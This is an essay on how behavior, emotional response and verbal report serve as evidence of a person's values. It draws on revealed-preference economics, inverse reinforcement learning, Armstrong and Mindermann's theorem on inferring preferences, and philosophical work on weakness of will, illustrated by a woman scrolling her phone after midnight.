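# Choosing among behavior, affect and verbal report as evidence of human values

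## Three kinds of evidence about what a person values

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf, whether a guardian, a doctor or a friend ordering for the table, has to infer what that person values from what she chooses, how she responds emotionally and what she says, because values can't be observed directly. These three kinds of evidence usually agree, but philosophers and economists have long argued about which to trust when they don't. The question has become practical now that software learns what its users want by watching them and asking them.

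A woman is lying in bed at 12:40 a.m., scrolling through short videos on her phone. Nobody is making her do it, and she could turn the phone off. She feels flat but not distressed, and she last laughed at a clip forty minutes ago. If a friend asked what she was doing, she would say she wants to stop and go to sleep. She said much the same at lunch yesterday.

An assistant program on her phone, whose job is to serve her and not the company behind the video app, could load the next clip, suggest that she put the phone down, or lock the app until seven. To choose, it has to work out what she wants. Going by her choices, it should load the next clip, since she has picked another one about sixty times in a row. Going by her feelings, she is getting very little from the videos, but her flatness doesn't show what would be better (lying awake in the dark might be worse). Going by her words, it should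 lock the app. It isn't obvious which of these to trust. The scrolling could be an empty habit or the only hour of the day she has to herself. The flatness could be ordinary tiredness. And people say things like "I want to stop" about their phones whether or not they mean it.

Companies that build assistants have begun to write down what they want in such cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, her final goals, her unstated standards, her right to decide things within her own life, and her long-term flourishing. At twenty to one, these conflict. Her immediate desire seems to be for another clip, her flourishing probably calls for sleep, and her autonomy means that the decision is hers either way. The document warns against technology that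 its makers optimize for engagement (measured use, such as clicks, session length or return visits), and it accepts a user's reliance on the model where she "would endorse" it "on reflection". That gives some weight to what she would say after thinking about it, but the model must judge how to balance these considerations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive, which is hard to do without some view of what counts as evidence of a person's values.

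### The terms

A person's values are the things that matter to her for their own sake, such as her children or being good at her job. She has a preference when she ranks one thing above another. A signal is any observable evidence of what she values, whether a choice, an emotional response or a statement. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from her choices, and a stated preference is one she reports in words or on a rating scale. The woman with the phone has a revealed preference for another video and a stated preference for sleep. Affect means how pleasant or unpleasant her feelings are, how keyed up or calm she is (her arousal), and the emotions that build on these. Flatness is also affect, with pleasantness near zero and low arousal.

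Philosophers use the Greek word akrasia, or weakness of will, for acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best. The woman may be an example, but only if she still thinks at twenty to one, as she did at lunch, that sleep would be better, and only if she could put the phone down.

Value learning means building an AI system that infers from evidence what people value and acts on that inference. Such a system often stores its conclusions as a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes two ways researchers use reward functions. In reinforcement learning, researchers supply the reward, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers supply examples of behavior, and the system looks for a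 reward function under which that behavior would be the best choice.

We can apply the inverse method to the phone. Each time a clip ends, the woman can watch another or go to sleep, and sixty times she watches another. If we assume that she always picks what is best for her, a function that gives 2 to another clip and 1 to sleep fits that record, and one with the values swapped doesn't. This is a normative assumption, a premise about which conduct counts as correct. Without it, the swapped function fits just as well, and implies that she keeps failing to get what is better for her. Her own statement, taken at face value, also ranks sleep higher.

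### Wanting, liking and approving

One way to sort conflicts among behavior, affect and verbal report is by the states of mind behind them. Wanting is the pull toward an option, liking is the pleasure it gives, and approving is the judgement that it is worth choosing. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, but four are enough here.

| Wanting | Liking | Approving | Example |
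|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Dinner with an old friend |
| yes | no | no | The phone after midnight |
| no | yes | yes | A swim that she enjoys every time and can rarely get out of the house for |
| no | no | yes | Filing a tax return |

In everyday English "want" covers nearly everything, so when the woman says "I want to stop", she is reporting, in the scheme's terms, that she approves of stopping. In the scheme's narrow sense of the word, she wants the next clip. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) similarly distinguishes two senses of "desire". A person may find a thing truly appealing, or she may merely be disposed to pursue it. Heathwood links the mere disposition to the work of the psychologist Kent Berridge, whose brain research separates wanting from liking.

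An example of every combination would show that each of the three states can occur with or without the others, but not that they are independent. They probably aren't, since people may well enjoy a thing more when they approve of it. The scheme is also incomplete, because a soldier may carry out an order that he feels no pull toward, takes no pleasure in and thinks wrong. We could count his fear of punishment as "wanting", but then the word would mean little more than "whatever made him act".

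Observers usually infer wanting from choices, liking from faces, voices and bodies, and approving from statements, but the kind of evidence does not settle which state of mind produced it. A questionnaire that asks "how much are you enjoying this, from 0 to 10?" collects statements about liking. Approval also affects choices. Suppose that on some evenings the woman leaves her phone charger in the kitchen at nine, because she knows what will happen if it is by the bed. This is as much a choice as any of the sixty taps, but it expresses her judgement about midnight rather than the pull she feels once midnight comes. An assistant that looked only at her conduct would find a revealed preference for having the phone out of reach and another for scrolling on it. Facial expressions are ambiguous too, since a person can frown because she is concentrating or smile because she is polite.

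### The target and the evidence

"What does she really want?" combines two questions: what her values consist in, and how reliably a given signal tracks them. A bathroom scale can be good or bad evidence of body weight, but no one supposes that weight consists in the reading. People do confuse values with the evidence for them, and economists did so for understandable reasons. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry recounts, and harder still to compare between people. Preferences seemed easier to study because choices could reveal them and money could be used to measure them.

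Heathwood traces how economists went from treating desires as evidence of welfare to treating satisfied preference as welfare itself. In 1920, the economist A. C. Pigou still held that welfare is made up of states of consciousness, and he used desires, measured in money, as indirect evidence of them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness, and by 1977 John Harsanyi could write that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences.

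There are better arguments for that change than ease of measurement, which is a poor one. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how anyone could benefit her with things that will never appeal to her.

Philosophers mostly discuss what a person values under the name of well-being, meaning what is good for the person herself. But her values can extend beyond her own good. For example, she may tell the truth because she cares about truthfulness, even when it badly harms her and benefits nobody else. Still, the main theories of well-being are also the main candidates for what an assistant should try to serve, and whether behavior, affect or verbal report is the direct evidence depends on the theory.

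If the target is pleasure, as hedonists hold, affect is direct evidence of it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who gave hedonism its simplest form, scored an experience by its duration and intensity, so an hour of feeling flat scores roughly zero. A person's choices then matter only as forecasts of how she will feel, both tonight in bed and tomorrow at work. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to write a novel and the machine gives them only the feeling of having written one.

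Desire theorists escape the experience machine objection, since someone on the machine who wants to write a novel never writes one. They hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, and most of them give stronger desires more weight. On this view choice seems to be the most direct evidence, but that depends on which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning, with ample supplies for life. The addict comes out ahead if we add up her satisfied desires, yet Parfit thought few people would accept the offer. An endless feed of clips is a mild version of the same thing. Parfit's answer was to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. A tap on a screen is weak evidence of such a desire, so her statements become the better guide.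 Heathwood points out that some people have no such desires, and some can't have them. He also suggests counting only desires for what a person finds truly appealing, which would make affect relevant again. The goal of satisfying her desires therefore doesn't by itself settle whether to rely on behavior, affect or verbal report.

Another group of theories bases well-being on a person's own considered judgement. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls these reflexive theories, on which well-being is a person's relation to herself or her life, such as being satisfied with it or endorsing it. What she says is then direct evidence of her well-being, provided that she means it and has thought about it. Some versions add that the judgement must not rest on a falsehood. On this view, a woman who is happy because she wrongly believes that her husband adores her lacks well-being, so she could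 sincerely say that her life is going well and be mistaken.

If false beliefs can disqualify a judgement, a natural next step is to say that what counts is what she would want if she knew, and vividly appreciated, all the relevant facts. Heathwood gives the example of someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know they have developed a severe cherry allergy. On this informed-desire view, no signal is direct, because every signal comes from the person as she is, not as she would be if fully informed. The closest available signal might be her opinion after a month of late nights and a month of early ones.

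Satisfying a person's informed preferences may not benefit her as she is now. James Griffin observed that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now would do him no good. The usual fix is to ask what a person's informed self would want for her actual self. But the informed self might feel only disdain for the ignorant one, and if the theorist stipulates that the informed self wants what is good for the actual self, the definition becomes circular. Gabriel adds that a machine that aims at informed preferences has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, and that full information is compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or to others.

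Objective-list theorists go further and hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If health is on the list, research on sleep may be better evidence of whether the scrolling is good for the woman than anything she does, feels or says.

Mistakes about reliability and mistakes about the target need different remedies. If an assistant reads a user's face through the camera and mistakes a resting expression for boredom, better training data would help. But suppose it predicts her next tap perfectly and treats that tap as what is good for her. If that is the wrong target, more data won't correct it. Gabriel similarly argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done simply by studying what people do or already believe, because people could be mistaken.

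Much of the theory may not matter for the woman with the phone. Sleep is probably the better choice whether we count her pleasure through tomorrow evening, her desires about her life, or her considered judgement. Only counting her momentary desires clearly favors the next clip. The open question in her case is mostly about evidence, above all whether she means what she says.

In other cases, behavior, affect and verbal report agree, but it is still unclear what the person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest possible age and has lived a very sheltered life. He can stay a monk or work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, and he chooses to stay because he has no conception of either job. Even if he is content and says so, he might have preferred gardening had he known more about it. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel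 quotes, observed the same problem in real life. People who have had few opportunities and little hope can become reconciled to deprivation and want less than they would have wanted in better circumstances.

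## What choices can and cannot reveal on their own

Economists have trusted choices more than any other evidence of what people want, and some once hoped to need no other evidence. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility or any other state of mind, by deriving it from conditions on what people buy. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the programme instead became a way to infer preferences from choices. In 1950 Houthakker showed that a stricter version of Samuelson's condition had the same implications for demand as the theory of preferences Samuelson wanted to replace, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.

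### The weak axiom

Economists now call Samuelson's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks X when she could have had Y, she must never pick Y over X from another menu. If she takes one item from every possible menu and keeps to this rule, she behaves exactly as if she had a ranking and took the top item each time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Erna, a dinner guest whose choices break the axiom. Her host offers her the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and she takes nothing. Had the basket also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, so no ranking of the three options fits both choices. Erna chooses this way because she thinks it impolite to take the last piece of fruit, not because she is confused.

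An economist can reconcile Erna's choices with the axiom by counting "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange left over" as different options. Beck discusses a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. But if observers may split options as finely as they like, no choices can break the axiom, because nobody faces exactly the same menu twice. To tell which splits are sensible, the observer needs a view about what matters to Erna, which is what he was hoping to learn from her choices.

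### Beliefs, attention and error

Even consistent choices reveal a preference only if the observer also knows what the person thought she was choosing. Beck borrows an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what he eats next. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon revealed preference altogether. He thinks its defenders had a legitimate worry about testing theories but wrongly concluded from it that they could not mention subjective states.

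The person must also have noticed the alternatives, and shoppers don't consider every brand before they buy. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay try to infer from choices alone which options a person noticed. They assume that removing an item she didn't notice doesn't change what else she notices. So if removing an item she hadn't picked changes her choice, she must have noticed that item and passed it over. Erna takes the apple when there is an orange and nothing when there isn't, so by this method she noticed the orange and prefers the apple to it. That may well be true, but she switched because of manners.

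Columbia University lecture slides on the model note that, under this method, a person who never breaks the weak axiom reveals no preference, because she may have looked at only one item on each menu. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice can be rewritten as cases of limited attention, so a record of choices that fits another explanation will often fit an attention explanation too.

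Choices can also result from error. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who receives two candidates' files and takes the top one, whoever it belongs to. An observer who thinks the files' contents mattered will wrongly infer a preference between the candidates. In a more extreme case, a person knows clearly what she desires but systematically does the opposite, because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. Her choices satisfy the axiom of revealed preference and fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of what she desires.

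Even if people never made mistakes, their choices alone would not be enough to reveal what they value. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine someone who picks cake over a painful death every time she has the choice. Her choices cannot rule out that she would most like to have a painful death imposed on her without being asked, because giving her a choice changes the situation. We reject that possibility using common sense about people.

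### Inferring rewards from noisy choices

Inverse reinforcement learning has much the same aim as revealed preference, with a machine in the economist's place. Engineers often prefer it to plain imitation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because a machine that knows what a person is after can do better than she does and can cope with places where nobody has watched her. The first methods, from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, looked for the reward function under which the observed conduct beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Researchers have mostly moved to a noisy version since, in which the person usually picks the better option and sometimes slips. It makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(b × its value):

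P(option) = exp(b × value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(b × value) over all the options

At b = 0 the person picks at random, and when b is large she picks the best option nearly every time. If b is 1 and the woman with the phone values another clip at 2 and sleep at 1, as before, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so she watches another clip with probability 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%.

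If she chose a clip 73% of the time, the chance of sixty in a row would be about seven in a billion. A program that learns from her record will therefore raise b, or widen the gap between the two values, until sixty in a row is unsurprising. (It can't tell which to change, because the prediction depends only on b times the gap.) This works well if her slips are random. But if she is bad at stopping after midnight, she makes the same slip sixty times, and the program treats each one as further evidence that she values the clips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong.

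If b is instead −1, with values of −2 for the clip and −1 for sleep, the products are still 2 and 1, so the formula again gives 73%. But sleep is now the better option, as it was with the swapped values earlier, so she tends to pick the worse one. She is Rubinstein and Salant's upside-down chooser with some noise added. Watching her in other situations won't distinguish this case from the original one, because flipping the sign of b and of every value leaves the prediction unchanged on every menu.

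### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem extends well beyond this one formula. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which is whatever in her turns the reward function into conduct, including her skill, biases and lapses. Together the two produce a policy, which is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer knows this policy completely, as no real observer does, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer.

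An observer can't rule out any reward function from a person's choices alone, however many he sees. Any reward function fits her behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces her actual policy. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best, and a machine that has seen a person only in a coffee shop can observe her elsewhere.

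The observer also has no safe plan. Whatever he does on her behalf, her reward function could be one under which his plan loses at least half as much as the worst plan could possibly lose.

This is not much of a problem on its own, because scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can exclude, and they use Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to choose among them. But Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing. By that measure, explanations the razor would seem to exclude, such as a planner that ignores rewards, are very simple. All of the pairs below predict exactly what the woman with the phone does.

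| Planner | Reward function | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed script whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing is good or bad for her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing available |
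| Plans sensibly, but gives in to temptation at night | Sleep above another clip | She would be better off asleep |
| The sensible planner, reversed | Another clip above sleep | The scrolling is good for her, and her lapses are the evenings when she leaves the charger in the kitchen |

The first three rows are the degenerate pairs. To see why they are so simple, suppose the shortest explanation that fits her is a program of a million bits. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" makes the program produce her policy, and adding a second, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then maximize", makes it produce a degenerate pair. If the two instructions take 500 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,500 bits. So the best possible explanation can be shorter than the degenerate ones by only a small fixed amount, however complicated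 the woman is. The reversed pair in the last row needs even fewer extra bits, since it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain information that the policy doesn't: which of a person's acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency of an irrelevant number to affect what people will pay. In one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, and a full account of a person's planning would have to specify why it was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and some participants in a study of choices between gambles changed their minds about which answer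 was rational after hearing an argument. This evidence is suggestive at best, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim as a conjecture. Even without the conjecture, the reversed pair shows that simplicity can't separate a set of values from its exact opposite, so it is not much of a guide to what anyone wants.

One weakness of the proof is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like flipping a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of reasonable. Samuelson described a similar problem in physics in his Nobel lecture. A falling apple can be described as accelerating at a constant rate or as following the path that minimizes a certain integral, and he declined to argue about which was simpler,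 since "simplicity is in the eye of the beholder". Nobody takes the second description to mean that the apple wants anything. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the theorem, adds that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the other ways machine-learning researchers favor simple models, though he suspects that those would fail too.

Looking inside the person's head may help, but it can still leave their values ambiguous. Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it keeps pressing a second button. We know the agent's entire program, but it fits three interpretations: the switch overrode what the agent wanted, as coercive brain surgery might; it freed the agent from an annoying obligation; or it changed what the agent enjoys.

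Armstrong and Mindermann give a more hopeful example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds an excellent hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. If she judges her chances by the cards, she expects to win and is calling because she wants the money. If she judges by Bob's manner, she expects to lose and is calling to flatter him by letting him win. Anyone who could read the procedure in her head would know which explanation was right, provided they could identify which parts of it represent the cards and Bob.

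### People read each other all the time

People work out what others want all day long and are often correct, so many at first think the theorem must be wrong. Armstrong accepts that people can do this. His explanation is that evolution has given them similar ways of guessing at one another's motives, so their guesses tend to agree with each other and with what the person would report about herself. These shared ways of guessing add assumptions that behavior alone doesn't provide. They work less well between cultures, and he doubts that they would work at all on minds very different from ours. When a programmer collects examples of clickbait and trains a detector on them, the programmer's own sense of what readers would regret clicking on is built into the detector, usually without anyone noticing.

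A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that ordinary observations could largely reveal what a person wants. He had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and could have used it to make a sandwich or to stab himself, and he didn't try to stab himself. He argued that this ruled out the theory that he always does what he least wants. Armstrong replied that it is easy to rule out any particular reward function, but that a vast number of others remain possible. It also seems to me that the example counts against the theory only because we already know that people would rather not be stabbed.

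Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of inverse reinforcement learning, made a similar objection with a better example. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agrees, but in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* he recalls trying to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failing because she missed the opening he had left her. Telling the two cases apart requires context as well as the moves, and a machine needs some source for its understanding of that context.

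Armstrong suggests that language models already have it, because they have been trained on a great deal of writing in which people explain one another's behavior. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had made a suboptimal move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was encouraging to play, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Models have improved greatly since then, which strengthens this reply to the theorem.

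This method still relies on premises that someone chooses. A commenter who repeated the test got sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and unhelpful ones from the original version. That feedback could have come from other people following other instructions. Armstrong worries that a model may handle the phrase "human flourishing" well in text without meaning by it what people mean, or without extending it to new situations as they would.

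### Building the mistakes into the model

Another reply is to describe people's mistakes instead of treating them as noise. Köszegi and Rabin consider a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times and bets on tails, although a bet on heads offers a better chance of the prize. She may enjoy betting on change, but more likely she thinks tails is due. If we assume her liking for money doesn't depend on coin flips, her bet reveals this false belief, which in turn helps reveal her tastes. Suppose after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. She has assigned the blueberries to the outcome she thinks more likely, so she probably likes them better.

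Evans and colleagues implemented this approach in a program. Their simulated agents walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch, and they give too much weight to a treat that is close by. Alice doesn't foresee this. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program starts with a wide range of possible tastes, beliefs, and degrees of impatience and randomness, then calculates how probable each combination is given the route. From Alice's route, it infers that she is either very erratic or was tempted. If she was tempted, she must prefer the cafe to the donut shop, or she wouldn't have headed there, but not by enough to walk past the donuts.

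From three lunches, two at a donut shop and one at the cafe, a model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts. The program, which allows for temptation, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe. Of 50 people shown the same lunches, 54% said she prefers the cafe. The margin was seven points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply count visits.

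In two other experiments, people explained the walks. In one, the 120 participants had seen the agent go to the cafe on earlier occasions, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, people had no such history and wrote their own explanations (31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's). They suggested temptation less often than a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open, or a plain preference for one shop over another. The program also ranked those two explanations above temptation. People evidently explain a choice by temptation when they have some independent reason to think that the person wanted something else.

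Agreement with human judges is good evidence that the program's premises match people's, but it can't show that those premises are right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. They also rule out the reversed reading, in which an agent systematically picks what she likes least, because their version of b runs only from zero (random choice) to infinity (perfect choice). This restriction is sensible, but it didn't come from the data.

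### Normative assumptions

Such restrictions are normative assumptions, like the one the phone example needed. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines them as premises that favor one pair of planner and reward over another when both pairs produce the same policy. Because both pairs predict the same behavior, no observation of that behavior could support the premise. He concludes that these premises partly define a person's reward function, and that it is a mistake to think of them as tools for discovering one that already existed. A commenter pointed out that this conclusion assumes there are no independent facts about value that could make the premises true or false. Someone who believes in such facts can accept the theorem and still think that some normative assumptions are true.

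Armstrong's first candidate is regret. People often feel and express regret when things turn out differently from what they wanted, so we might assume that these expressions carry true information about rewards. He imagines someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. The person says "I'm happy with my gift" if given the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if given the iPhone. Under the assumption, these statements imply that the sword is at least as good as the iPhone. Otherwise, they are just noises the person makes in certain circumstances and reveal nothing about which gift is better.

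The assumption still allows an absurd reading, in which the person wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and is so bad at getting what they want that they tell the truth every time. Armstrong's remedy is to let the person act as well as speak. If they repeatedly try to get the sword and then say they are pleased with it, the absurd reading requires one planner for getting things and a different one for talking about them. That is more complicated, so preferring simpler explanations begins to help once a normative assumption is in place.

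Expressions of regret are only sometimes sincere. Someone who unwraps a present in front of a beloved but formal relative will say they are happy with it, whether or not they are. The assumption that regret is evidence of values therefore needs exceptions for politeness and similar cases, which make it complicated too and remove most of the benefit of its simplicity. Armstrong also warns that a machine relying on regret alone might simply try to minimize regret. A commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice, whose regret would therefore be no evidence of their values.

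Researchers can try to distinguish sincere from insincere regret by asking people whether they meant it, or whether others in that situation usually would. But people can give misleading answers to these questions too. A machine trained to spot lies would still depend on people to label the examples, and those labels are also human statements with their own biases. Having different people do the labelling only means judging one group's statements by another group's opinions.

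Armstrong's other source of premises is emotion, which he introduces with the example of anchoring. Nearly everyone agrees that people who offer more for a product after hearing a high random number are making a mistake. Nobody thinks they value paying prices close to numbers they have recently heard. If they instead offer more because the seller complimented them, or less because the seller insulted them, that is less clearly a mistake. If the exchange is also being broadcast to the world, Armstrong would call it perfectly rational. The change in price could be the same in every case, but the later cases involve something that people recognize as mattering to them, such as pride or shame.

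He therefore proposes identifying the main emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before a machine analyzes their answers, so that it has some guide to which answers count. He concedes that this is vague and that other people and cultures would make these distinctions differently. Teaching a machine to recognize shame also takes labelled examples, so this method still depends on somebody's answers.

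## Akrasia and the question of which side speaks for the person

Regret usually comes after an act, but a person can also judge an act to be a mistake while she is doing it, and carry on. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that this ever happens. He claimed that nobody who knows or believes that another course is better will keep doing what he is doing. If Socrates was right, the woman with the phone doesn't really think at twenty to one that she would be better off asleep, whatever she would tell a friend, and an assistant could infer her judgement from her taps.

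The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out a modern version of this view, which the philosopher R. M. Hare defended. Hare thought that judging "I ought to stop" includes commanding oneself to stop, and that nobody sincerely accepts a command and then disobeys it when able to obey. On his view, someone who seems to act against her judgement either can't help it or is only repeating what other people would say she ought to do. Both things happen, but J. L. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." In his example, an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner is cut into one segment per guest, and he takes two. He doesn't snatch at them or wolf them down, and nothing suggests that he couldn't have stopped at one.

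### Davidson's answer

In 1970 the American philosopher Donald Davidson traced the puzzle to two principles, each of which sounds right by itself:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.

Together these principles imply that a woman who judges sleep to be better wants it more, and so won't intentionally watch another clip. The scheme of wanting, liking and approving lets a person approve of one thing and feel a stronger pull toward another, so it rejects the second principle and avoids this result. Davidson kept the principle because he thought judgements about what is best must have a special connection to action. Hare had pointed out that without this connection, choosing what you think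 worst would be no odder than deciding which stone nearby is the roundest and picking up a different one.

Davidson's solution depends on the phrase "all things considered". In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Hercule Poirot can observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, the woman can hold that everything she knows favors sleep without concluding, flatly, that sleep is better. The two principles apply only to the flat conclusion, so she can hold the first judgement and keep scrolling without contradicting herself. Davidson thought she was still irrational, because a rational person does what she judges best on all the reasons available to her. She has a reason to watch another clip (it might be funny) but no reason to let that one outweigh the rest.

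Most later philosophers think this leaves out the clearest cases. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid, that he thinks it would be best to abstain, and that he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't quite reached the conclusion he stated.

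The puzzle is easier to solve if more than one process in the brain can control what a person does. *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* distinguishes a deliberative system, a habitual one and a hardwired one. It cites experiments in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then spoiled the reward by pairing it with something noxious. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but rats trained for longer continued. If the woman's scrolling works like that, her sixty taps are better evidence of what once rewarded her than of what she values tonight.

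### Broken resolutions

Davidson's akratic person acts against a judgement she holds at the time. Holton (2003) argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that people usually mean something else by weakness of will. He imagines a man who accepts all the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to rare steak. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop and never will, he is akratic, and there is something odd about him, but he isn't weak-willed.

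The first man breaks a resolution, an intention meant partly to hold out against desires he expects to have later. For Holton, weakness of will means unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was supposed to defeat. The word "unreasonably" is needed because some resolutions are silly. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, acts reasonably if they drink after one.

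The woman with the phone may have broken a resolution without being akratic. Perhaps she resolved at lunch to be asleep by midnight, and has since convinced herself that one late night won't hurt. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman quotes Holton as saying that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement" and not just by overcoming it. An assistant that waits until 12:40 to ask what she thinks best may get an answer shaped by the temptation.

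Alison McIntyre points out that if akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, is worse than rationalization, a person can avoid the worse failing by talking herself into approving of what she is about to do. McIntyre thinks staying clear-headed is usually better. It is also more useful to anyone trying to help, because someone who says "I should stop" as she scrolls provides evidence that would be missing if she had rationalized her scrolling.

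### The case for siding with judgement

When a person's desires conflict, the stronger one doesn't necessarily represent her. In a 1971 paper explained in course notes from Pomona College, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared addicts whose cravings may be equally strong. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last attitude a second-order volition. Another, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins.

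The unwilling addict can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own because he has sided with his desire to quit. His claim sounds like nonsense if we think of a person as the sum of his desires. On Frankfurt's view, a person's will is free when it conforms to his second-order volitions, and the unwilling addict's doesn't. Someone acting for him therefore has a reason to put his wish to quit above his craving, even if they don't think drugs are bad. The wish is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences, and some of the rules for combining signals rely on meta-preferences.

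Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is just another desire, and asked why it should have any special claim to speak for the person. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, the series never ends. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, but Watson called this arbitrary. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later granted that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

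A man who is attracted to other men may wish he weren't, because his church taught him that it is wrong. Like the addict who wishes he didn't want the drug, he has a desire about a desire. On Frankfurt's account, an assistant has the same reason to help him suppress the attraction as to help the addict quit, but many people who would gladly help the addict would hesitate to help this man do that.

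### The case against it

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is the usual example of a person whose judgement is worse than his conduct. Huck believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974, and McIntyre later used it to argue that acting against one's judgement isn't always irrational. The judgement that Huck thinks of as his considered view rests mainly on the property rights of Jim's owner. It leaves out Huck's affection for Jim and much else that matters.

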